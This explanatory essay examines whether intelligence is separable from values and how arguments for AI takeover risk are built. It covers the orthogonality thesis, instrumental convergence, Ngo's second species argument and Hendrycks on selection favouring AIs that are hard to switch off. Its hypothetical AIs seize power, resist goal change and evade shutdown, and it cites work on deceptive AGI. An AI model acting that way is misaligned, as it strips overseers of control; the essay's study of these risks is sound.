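# Whether intelligence can be separated from human values, and what follows for the risk from superintelligence

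## What it means to separate intelligence from values

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a very intelligent machine would care about the things people care about. Many of those who expect danger from advanced AI think it need not. They think a machine could outdo every human at science, strategy and persuasion and still want something pointless, the standard example being to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, Bostrom claims that possible minds can sit more or less anywhere on the graph.

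Some critics hold that intelligence cannot work without emotions and values. Others grant that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist but doubt that anybody will build one. A separate dispute is about what would follow if Bostrom is right. A machine could lack our values without competing with us, though people on both sides often treat the two as the same thing.

### The terms

The word "intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this debate. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on what dozens of existing definitions have in common to define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," where an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. By that standard, a chess program is not very intelligent, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom's similar working definition is skill at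 prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all kinds of thinking.

Some critics object that the definition of intelligence doesn't specify any goals. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on a public debate between the two computer scientists, describes them as talking past each other on this point. Russell called a system intelligent if it could steer the future toward many different goals. Mitchell would not call a machine intelligent if it burned up the universe's energy on a simple errand, since it would lack common sense that any person has. They do disagree about the word, but resolving that would not settle the question of risk, because we can still ask, without using the word, whether something could have the power to steer the future and lack that common sense.

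A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but most people do it because not filing would get in the way of everything else they want. Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if it steers toward that outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

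Values are the standing preferences by which an agent ranks outcomes or actions, whether or not they are moral. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls them "systematic preferences" and points out how many of them people use without noticing. Someone buying a household product weighs price, safety, looks, durability and convenience, but could not write down the formula for combining them. When King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, he forgot that he also valued being able to eat. The paperclip-maker has values in this sense too, though its only one is making paperclips.

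This report uses "emotions" to mean states that direct attention and rank options. In Heylighen's example, a creature is approaching something it wants when a twig cracks. Its fear, which other concerns had outweighed until then, takes over, and it flees. One can describe what fear does here without settling whether such a state must also feel like something.

### Hume on reason and the passions

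The idea that thinking and wanting are separate is much older than computers. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He held that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. If he cared about neither, the result wouldn't matter to him. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." By "passions" he meant desires of every kind, including calm ones such as benevolence, which people easily mistake for reason.

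Hume thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person acting on it chose means that would not work. If neither error was present, he thought it was not unreasonable even to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger."

Bostrom uses Hume to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn what is good and then want it. If Hume was right, learning what is good would not be enough to make the mind want it. Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume, because an agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs. *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong's essay defending the thesis, treats it as a narrower claim similar to Hume's, but about intelligence and final goals rather than reason and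 morality.

But Hume supports the argument only up to a point. He said that reason does not supply our ends, but he did not say that a reasoner's ends were likely to be strange, and he thought nature had given human beings kindness to children and love of life. He also wrote that a passion makes us look for the causes and effects of whatever it concerns, so emotion directs reasoning. People who think intelligence depends on emotion can quote that passage as fairly as Bostrom quotes the others.

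### How a language model is trained

Hume could take the passions as given by nature, but an AI system's have to come from somewhere else, and several positions in this debate depend on where. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network: a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. Developers first train it to predict text that people wrote. Given the start of a book, a news article or a forum thread, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the settings to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses this as maximizing the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection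 Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which a man must decide whether to recommend a friend for a job he wants himself. To continue it plausibly, the network needs some model of what each of them wants. Developers next train the network on sample conversations that show good answers. Then they use reinforcement, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to specify a final goal at any stage. People who stress the prediction stage tend to expect something like human values in the result, while people who stress reinforcement worry that the model will come to want whatever earned the score.

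### Three questions that people run together

The idea that intelligence can be separated from values raises three questions, and an answer to one does not answer the others. The first is about possibility, whether a highly intelligent mind could have any goal at all. The second is about likelihood, whether minds built by real methods would have goals unrelated to ours. The third is about rivalry, whether a mind with different goals would be our rival.

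OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training an early language model on the choices of human raters, who picked the best of four samples. A change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so that training pushed the model toward whatever the raters would like least. This would ordinarily have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped a penalty term, and the model kept writing natural English. Because the raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else. The bug reversed the model's aim without harming its fluency, which is some evidence that ability can be separated from aim. But GPT-2 was a weak system, and an aim produced by reversing human ratings is still related to human values.

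Whether a mind is possible is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to build it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says explicitly in *Orthogonality Thesis* that the thesis concerns the space of possible designs and implies nothing about what a researcher would want to build. Readers still miss this distinction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one, though the post concedes that the poll's wording was ambiguous. A test by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the difference between possible and likely minds. It uses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone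 tumors in order to run trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an outdated model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and whether it would do this. It refused and gave moral reasons. A mind that would follow the bare instruction is possible, but this model, built by real methods, did not answer as such a mind would. A chat reply is thin evidence, however, of what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own.

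Sharing a goal can make two agents rivals. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant retells a joke about Francis I of France, who is supposed to have pledged that he wanted what the Emperor Charles V wanted, meaning Milan. An agent whose values are very different from ours can also be harmless. One of Bostrom's imaginary minds wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If it needed only a beach and some time, nobody would have a reason to fight it. The worry is that it would seek more than that.

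### From separability to catastrophe

People who expect catastrophe join answers to all three questions into a chain. Vincent Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, compress it into two premises. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) spreads it over six, with a deadline of 2070, and puts the overall chance at about 5 percent. Five steps are enough to keep the main disputes apart:

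1. Separability: a highly intelligent AI could have more or less any final goal, so intelligence by itself does not guarantee human values.
2. Missed values: the methods developers really use will produce at least one superintelligent AI whose final goals leave out much of what humans care about.
3. Instrumental convergence: that AI will seek survival, resources and power, because these help with almost any final goal.
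4. Superior power: it will be better than humans at getting them.
5. Loss of control: humans will therefore lose control of their future for good, and that will be a catastrophe.

Separability matters less to the case for risk than its fame suggests. It removes one source of comfort, the thought that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too wise to do harm. The case depends more on the claim that training will fail to give an AI the values we intend, which no argument about possible minds can establish. Yudkowsky draws both a hopeful and a grim conclusion from separability. He holds that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also possible to fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

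Convergence also combines several claims that Thorstad separates: that power would help with many goals, that AI systems will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The catastrophe requires the third claim, and showing that power is useful establishes only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well.

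### Where the main positions break the chain

Some people see advanced AI as a second species that would displace humans from control as humans displaced other animals. They accept all five steps, and everyone else rejects at least one.

People who think intelligence depends on emotions and values deny that it can be separated from values, at least in any mind that could cope with the real world. Heylighen argues that language models pick up knowledge and values from the same human text and use both to find what is relevant. He rejects convergence for them too. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine), Melanie Mitchell doubts that anyone could insert a goal into a general intelligence from outside, because human intelligence is bound up with goals, a sense of self and a culture.

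People who think greater intelligence changes what a mind wants object to different steps in the argument. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another forum post, suggests that an AI able to work out mathematical facts could also work out moral facts, in which case intelligence and values would not be separable in the most intelligent minds. Müller and Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They find separability plausible for skill at reaching given goals, but superior power requires general intelligence, and a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that an AI devoted to making paperclips is possible but argues that such a narrow goal would not survive self-improvement and competition. It predicts that the AIs that win out will value intelligence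 itself but may not care whether humans survive, which would leave most of the danger in place.

If AI stays a tool, a service or an institution, the chain fails at missed values and convergence, because both steps assume an agent with its own final goals. People who expect humans and AI to live together accept that AI may become more powerful but deny that loss of control must follow. People who expect a merger deny that there will be two parties to contend for control. A few people accept everything up to the last clause but dispute the word "catastrophe," because they think our successors might be wiser than we are. Others doubt the step about superior power, because they think there are many kinds of intelligence and that no single one puts a species in charge.

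## The view that any level of intelligence can serve any goal

Separability, the first step in the argument, depends on a deliberately narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man always prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be very intelligent in Bostrom's narrow sense. If intelligence were defined so that nobody with silly goals counted as intelligent, the thesis would be false, but a machine with silly goals would be just as powerful.

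### Weak and strong orthogonality

Bostrom's thesis is a claim of weak orthogonality, meaning that a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips could exist. He says in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

Strong orthogonality adds that building such a mind poses no special difficulty. Yudkowsky supports this claim by imagining aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People could work out which plan would yield the most paperclips, doing scientific research where it helped. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to solve the same problem, so its thinking need not be any harder, and it would not need a blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless. The claim covers only goals that somebody could pursue for pay, which excludes impossible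 goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

This is persuasive about planning. But the people in the story have minds that developed while they wanted many other things, so the story doesn't show whether a mind that had only ever wanted paperclips would become as capable as they are. Yudkowsky intends the strong claim to be refutable. He would count it as evidence against the claim if an AI had special difficulty keeping the goal of making paperclips, or passing it to a successor, and an AI that was kind to all thinking beings did not.

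### Beliefs and overriding desires

Bostrom's appeal to Hume will not persuade the many philosophers who think that a belief about what is good can motivate someone by itself. He therefore describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

Even if believing that killing is wrong makes any mind somewhat reluctant to kill, an AI might also have a desire for paperclips that is always stronger than this reluctance. It would then carry out whatever plan yields the most paperclips, including one that kills people. Alternatively, an AI might predict and plan superbly without ever forming the moral beliefs that would make it reluctant. Or its makeup could be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, yet still steers reliably toward some outcome.

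*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that arguments of this kind only describe something that could be true and would support the thesis if it were. This objection is fair against anyone who uses them to predict what AI will probably be like, but it has less force against weak orthogonality, for which one such mind is enough. The argument about overriding desire has a different gap. It describes an agent that already has both great intelligence and a dominant desire, so it can't show that the desire would have stayed dominant while the agent was becoming intelligent. People who think greater intelligence changes what a mind wants would raise this objection. All of these arguments, including Hume's, support only the weak version.

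### Arguments by construction

Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* (2013) tries to explain how one could get such a mind. Armstrong first narrows the thesis, which he calls false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function as an intelligent being. He sets such cases aside and turns to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. One can tie a reward signal to any measurable goal, so an AIXI could have the goal of making paperclips or curing disease.

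No real computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a being with AIXI's impossible resources that wants paperclips. Its task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. The result would be a highly intelligent paperclip-maker. The designer doesn't have to exist, because a sound design would work whether or not anyone ever found it. Anyone who denies that a highly able paperclip-maker is possible has to say that this being would fail, and that a human society with a million years and enormous resources would fail too.

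*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a preprint, objects to the use of AIXI, arguing that AIXI's performance depends on the abstract computer used to define it, so a bad choice can make it behave as badly as you like. The preprint concludes that intelligence is inseparable from embodiment and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore false. AIXI's dependence on the choice of computer is a good reason not to treat it as a pure intelligence that would work equally well in any body. But weak orthogonality requires only one suitable body for each goal, and this dependence alone gives no reason to think that the goal of making paperclips lacks one.

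Armstrong also argues that if people can build AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. Some designs keep the goal in a separate formula, called a utility function, which scores outcomes and which a programmer could replace with another. Other designs, such as neural networks, have no such formula. For these, he points to the variety of human goals, listing saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants" among his examples, and suggests that an AI could have any of these goals. People also work hard for ends they don't share when someone pays or threatens them, and this doesn't make them less intelligent. A single AI could therefore combine a capable part whose only goal is to survive with a simple part that threatens to erase it unless the number of paperclips goes up.

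For superintelligence, he imagines an oracle, a system that only answers questions and does so accurately. An AI of ordinary ability whose goal is to make paperclips could ask the oracle what would follow from each possible action, then choose the one with the best result. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligent paperclip-maker. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to say either that nobody could build the oracle or that it would stop predicting accurately when it served the wrong goal.

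These arguments partly support strong orthogonality, though Armstrong says they do not prove the thesis for agents we could build. The oracle argument assumes that a pure predictor is possible, which people who think intelligence depends on values would dispute. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that Armstrong mainly argues against the claim that every superintelligence would end up with one of a few goals. His arguments do not rule out a much looser connection between intelligence and goals. For instance, nearly all developers want an AI that gets along with people. If such an AI turned out to be about as easy to build as any other, most powerful AIs might be friendly even though unfriendly ones were possible.

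### A game played to win and then to lose

A small game shows how one method can serve opposite goals. The first player chooses move A, B or C, and the opponent then makes one of two replies. The game ends with a score, which is the number of points the first player wins by, or a negative number if the first player loses. Minimax is a standard method for such games, based on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the first player. It finds the lowest score that could follow each move and picks the move for which that score is highest. If s(m, r) is the score after move m and reply r, minimax picks the m that maximizes minᵣ s(m, r).

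| Move | Scores after the two replies | Worst case, playing to win | Reversed scores | Worst case, playing to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6, +9 | −6 | +6, −9 | −9 |
| B | +3, +5 | **+3** | −3, −5 | −5 |
| C | −4, −1 | −4 | +4, +1 | **+1** |

A program that plays to win chooses B and is sure to win by at least three points. If both players want to lose instead, as in the variant of chess where the aim is to get rid of your own pieces, the programmer can reverse the sign of all six final scores and run the same search. The program then chooses C and is sure to lose by at least one point. Move A could lead to the biggest win or the biggest loss, but the program avoids it both times because the opponent would choose whichever outcome the program didn't want. Strong orthogonality is true in a game this small, because losing on purpose takes exactly as much computation as winning.

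But this program could look at every ending, which is impossible in chess or Go because there are far too many. A real program looks some way ahead and then relies on estimates of how good the positions are, which it may have learned from many earlier games. Suppose our program can look no further than its own move. From long experience of playing to win, it has correctly learned that A is worth −6, B is worth +3 and C is worth −4. If it is then asked to lose and just reverses these estimates, it gets +6, −3 and +4, so it plays A. The opponent, who is also trying to lose, makes the reply it would have avoided when playing to win, and the program wins by nine points, the worst possible result. Its estimates were accurate only for games in which both players try to win, so it would have to learn new ones from many games in which both try to lose.

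So a program can use the same searching and learning methods for either goal, but not the judgment it has built up by using them. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that a system saves effort by working out recurring patterns in advance but gives up some generality, so a system that could serve any goal equally well would take a prohibitive amount of effort. This counts against the idea that someone could replace a finished mind's goal and leave all its skill intact. It doesn't refute strong orthogonality, because learning to lose might take no more effort than learning to win did.

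The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), notes that developers can use reinforcement to train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, as long as the reward does not come too rarely. He treats this as some evidence that goals and ability are independent in current AI. He leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the broad real-world competence of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, that level of ability would limit which goals a system could have.

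### What the paperclip maximizer was for

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both using the paperclip example by 2003. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, explains that they chose paperclips because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips lack the emotional pull of curing cancer or winning a war. Readers can therefore think about the structure of the problem without taking sides on the goal. The example was meant to show that a mind could be highly intelligent and still want something people consider almost worthless, and that it could destroy us without malice because we are made of material it could use. The second point relies on instrumental convergence as well as separability.

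People disagree about how the imaginary AI comes to want paperclips. On the common reading, someone tells it to make them and it obeys too literally. AI researchers call this an outer alignment failure, because the fault lies in the goal that people chose. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind an inner alignment failure, in which the developers try to instill some other goal and training leaves the AI wanting something that looks arbitrary to them. He now prefers the example of tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask an AI to make. More careful instructions might prevent an outer alignment failure, but they would not prevent an inner one.

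On either reading, the paperclip example doesn't show how likely an AI is to have such a goal, and even people who expect a catastrophe don't expect one caused by an AI making paperclips. It also doesn't prove that such a mind is possible, since people can imagine things that turn out to be impossible. The case for that possibility has to rest on arguments like Armstrong's.

### Whether human traits would appear anyway

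A superintelligence might not share our feelings, even the useful ones. Curiosity makes people learn, for example, but Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that another kind of mind could learn without it. They make this case in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who notices an odd patch of ground may dig there out of curiosity and find treasure. A different sort of mind could study past cases in which exploring led to something useful, estimate how often it does, and make a policy of checking odd patches whenever that took little effort. Decision theorists call this estimating the value of information. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the calculation to do better than the feeling, which evolved long before science. They point out that the mathematics of lightning bores many students, though it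 is far more useful than stories about Thor.

They treat boredom the same way. A superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake, and has a billion galaxies to work with, might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once a better recipe became too unlikely to be worth looking for, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. It would know that a human would find this tedious, but it would have no reason to care.

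Such a mind would not choose to acquire our feelings either. Suppose an AI's only goal is to fill the universe with titanium cubes, and somebody offers to make it capable of happiness. It may correctly predict that it would enjoy being happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that it would spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it declines. Similarly, you would presumably decline a pill that made you obsessed with titanium cubes, even if you knew you would be glad of it afterwards.

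Yudkowsky and Soares think the same holds for most of human psychology, including friendship, honor and a sense of humor. They also reject the hope that a mind clever enough to understand other people's pain must feel empathy. They argue that understanding pain would help an AI predict what people will do, but that it could make these predictions without caring about the people.

The argument refutes the claim that nothing else could do the work of human feelings and that intelligence therefore requires them. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI is unlikely to have human feelings, because the human way is only one of an enormous number of ways in which a mind can be effective. But the likelihood depends on which of those ways training tends to find, not just on how many there are. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.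 The game gives a reason to take that possibility seriously, since a program that cannot calculate everything needs ready-made judgments about what is worth looking at, and curiosity is one such judgment.

### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon argue that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses, and they give the example of programs that play chess or Go. Some already play far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to realize that it could win more reliably by seizing computing power or killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

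Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Under the argument for catastrophe, it can have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off," but apparently not the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled place to draw the line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't. If the program can step back from the game far enough to think about being turned off, they ask, why couldn't it step back further and wonder whether winning is worth it? People often do this. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point was for both of them to enjoy the game.

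The best reply is that the program can consider every thought on both lists, so there is no line between them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, distinguishes considering a statement from accepting it. A very intelligent mind can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that it is. Another statement on the second list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. To a mind whose only final goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, the statement is false, and the program rejects it because it is intelligent.

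The same reasoning covers reflection on final goals. A paperclip maximizer might well consider whether to care about ecosystems instead, but its only standard for comparing the two goals is which would lead to more paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer agrees to change its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

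If this is right, the argument needs only one sense of "intelligence." A program would use the same skill to come up with the idea of seizing computing power and to decide against giving up its goal. Dung adds that a superintelligence could be the best in the world at writing ethics papers yet have no motive to act on them.

Humans are still a difficult case for the reply because they reflect on their final goals and sometimes change them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. People who starve themselves for a cause seem to be counterexamples. He more plausibly suggests that training fixes the goals of many AI systems from outside, independently of how well the systems reason, and that human goals may not be fixed in this way. But then the reply depends on how developers train the AI rather than on what intelligence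 is.

Häggström acknowledges that his argument assumes a mind can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend. The argument would also fail if there were objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey, though he doubts that there are. He thinks people try out one purpose after another because they do not clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. The paperclip maximizer has a definite goal only because Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined it that way. A language model that learned from human writing might be as unsure of its final goals as people are, and in that case we could not use Häggström's argument to predict which goals it would choose after reflection.

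## The view that advanced AI would be a rival species

Even if a superintelligence could have any goal, it might never come into conflict with humans. Many people who expect danger argue that it would by comparing AI to a new species. Humans gained control of the planet from stronger and faster animals because they were more intelligent, and machines may soon be more intelligent than humans. The comparison implies that AI would compete with humans and win, which doesn't follow from separability alone.

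### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page that collects versions of the argument, quotes his definition of the problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes much more intelligent machines.

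Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. People can destroy a forest where gorillas live because they want the land, without hating gorillas. Russell defines the problem as a question and doesn't predict that machines will be hostile. But if we came to depend on machines as gorillas depend on us, the machines' goals would matter a great deal, and separability means that we could not count on their intelligence to make them kind.

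Nick Bostrom has used the same comparison to answer people who say we could always switch off a dangerous AI. In 2015 remarks that AI Impacts also quotes, he said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, but failed because humans can foresee threats and plan around them. He argued that a superintelligence would be better at this than we are.

### Ngo's four premises

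Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, turned the comparison into an explicit argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called it the second species argument, because humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. Ngo claims that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all four of these premises will turn out to be true:

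1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, which means that they will aim at outcomes we consider undesirable and will trade off against our own goals.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo defended the first premise in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said neural networks had kept improving for about seventy years as researchers gave them more computing power, with relatively few big changes in method. Developers could eventually give them as much computing power as a human brain uses, or as much as all human brains together. Ngo thought it overconfident to assume that such networks would still lack general intelligence, unless somebody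 could point to a specific reason. He also expected AIs to go well beyond the human level, because people can copy them cheaply and they could learn from one another and help design their successors. He suggested imagining what 10,000 of the best scientists, thinking a thousand times faster than they do now, could achieve after the equivalent of 500 years.

Ngo supports the second premise by arguing that many training environments reward an AI for pursuing goals, and that these goals will sometimes grow in scope when the AI meets new situations. An AI trained on thousands of short tasks might learn to keep pushing for results, even when a later task has no natural end. The scale of the goal matters because an agent whose only goal is to finish a report by noon would gain almost nothing from controlling a continent.

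The third premise rests on how hard it is to instil complicated human desires in a machine with the tools developers have. Ngo regards the formula that scores an AI during training as a tool for shaping its motives, so the AI may not adopt the formula as its goal. If gathering resources helps with nearly every training task, for example, the AI may come to want resources for their own sake, especially when what its developers intended is much harder to learn. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann later argued that an AGI trained like the most capable models of the time could learn to act deceptively.

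Bostrom's hypothetical AI that counts grains of sand has a goal that is worthless by our standards, but it could pursue that goal without interfering with ours. Ngo's argument therefore also depends on the claim that AIs pursuing their goals would leave us worse off in some way.

On the fourth premise, Ngo thinks misaligned AIs could take control through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. He says this depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, how tightly those systems are restricted, and whether governments and companies can cooperate.

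He is most confident in the first premise, then in the fourth, the third and the second. Except for the first, each of these judgments assumes that the earlier premises are true. His high confidence in the fourth, for instance, applies only to a world that already contains superintelligent agents with misaligned goals. If P(4 | 1, 2, 3) means the probability of the fourth premise given the first three, his ranking is:

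P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1, 2, 3) ≥ P(3 | 1, 2) ≥ P(2 | 1)

The chance that all four premises are true is the product of these probabilities. Ngo doesn't give figures, but someone who agreed with his ranking might choose 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent, which multiply to about 30 percent. A person can therefore find every premise more likely than not and still think the conclusion is probably false, though a 30 percent chance would be good reason to worry.

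### Altman on wanting the same thing

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, described the rivalry more bluntly in a blog post called "The Merge." AI Impacts dates the post to 2015, but FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* and The Nation (2026) date it to 2017. Altman wrote that two species are going to have conflict if they "both want the same thing and only one can have it," and that humans and machines would both want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond." He therefore thought the best outcome was probably for them to merge into one team whose members all care about each other. This could mean electrodes in the brain, or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Otherwise, humans might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence," like the small program that starts up a larger one and then has no further role.

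Altman seems right that two parties will be in conflict if both insist on something that only one can have. But this applies to AI only if an AI would want to be dominant, and the passage gives no reason to think it would.

In Ngo's argument, AIs become our rivals because their goals differ from ours and achieving those goals would leave us worse off, whereas in Altman's the rivalry arises because AIs want exactly what we want, as Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan. An AI that had absorbed human ambition from human writing would fit Altman's description well. Someone could therefore reject the orthogonality thesis completely and still expect a rivalry.

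### Natural selection among AIs

An AI might also come to behave like a rival even if nobody intended it and the AI didn't want power. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favor AIs that spread at our expense. He relies on three conditions identified by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection takes place wherever they hold, with or without genes.

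The first is variation, meaning that individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AIs, because a company, an army and a person who wants an assistant will adapt their systems to different needs. Groups of varied systems also tend to make more accurate decisions than a single system.

The second is retention, a loose form of inheritance in which each generation resembles the one before. Developers often build a new AI by modifying an old one. Even when they start from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked well. AIs can also imitate earlier AIs. Retention requires only some resemblance, not exact copying.

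The third is differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread faster than others. Users will adopt more copies of an AI that is useful to them or only appears to be. Hendrycks imagines one AI that is easy to deactivate and another that a business uses so much in its daily operations that turning it off would be very inconvenient. The business is much more likely to turn off the first, leaving the second to influence later systems.

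The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for these conditions, shows how this works:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)] / w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of successors a system leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more successors. The second measures how much successors differ from the systems they came from, and is zero if the copies are exact.

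Suppose that half of all AI systems are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy (z = 0). Each year, businesses get rid of 10 percent of the hard ones and 20 percent of the easy ones, and replace them with exact copies of the survivors, in proportion to the number of each type. The average survival rate w is 0.85 and its covariance with z is 0.025, so the share of hard ones rises by 0.025/0.85, or about three percentage points, in the first year. Their share reaches about 76 percent after ten years and about 91 percent after twenty, even if none of the systems wants to survive.

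The three conditions imply that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favor. If customers or regulators disliked systems that were hard to switch off, and businesses got rid of 20 percent of those each year and only 10 percent of the others, then by the same equation the share of systems that were hard to switch off would fall to about 9 percent in twenty years.

Hendrycks therefore needs a separate argument that competition rewards selfish traits. In one of his examples, one company tells its AI "don't break the law" and another tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law." The second AI has more options, so it will do better whenever there is a profitable crime that nobody would notice. Competitors will then have to copy it or fall behind. Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that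 people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed much better, but their makers did not fully understand them.

This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will accept systems they can't turn off, since a business has its own reasons to want a working off switch. Hendrycks replies that oversight will erode gradually, because a company that has checked its AI's work for months without finding a mistake will stop checking to save money. He also stresses that one careful developer can't solve the problem, because less careful ones will build AIs that outcompete the careful developer's.

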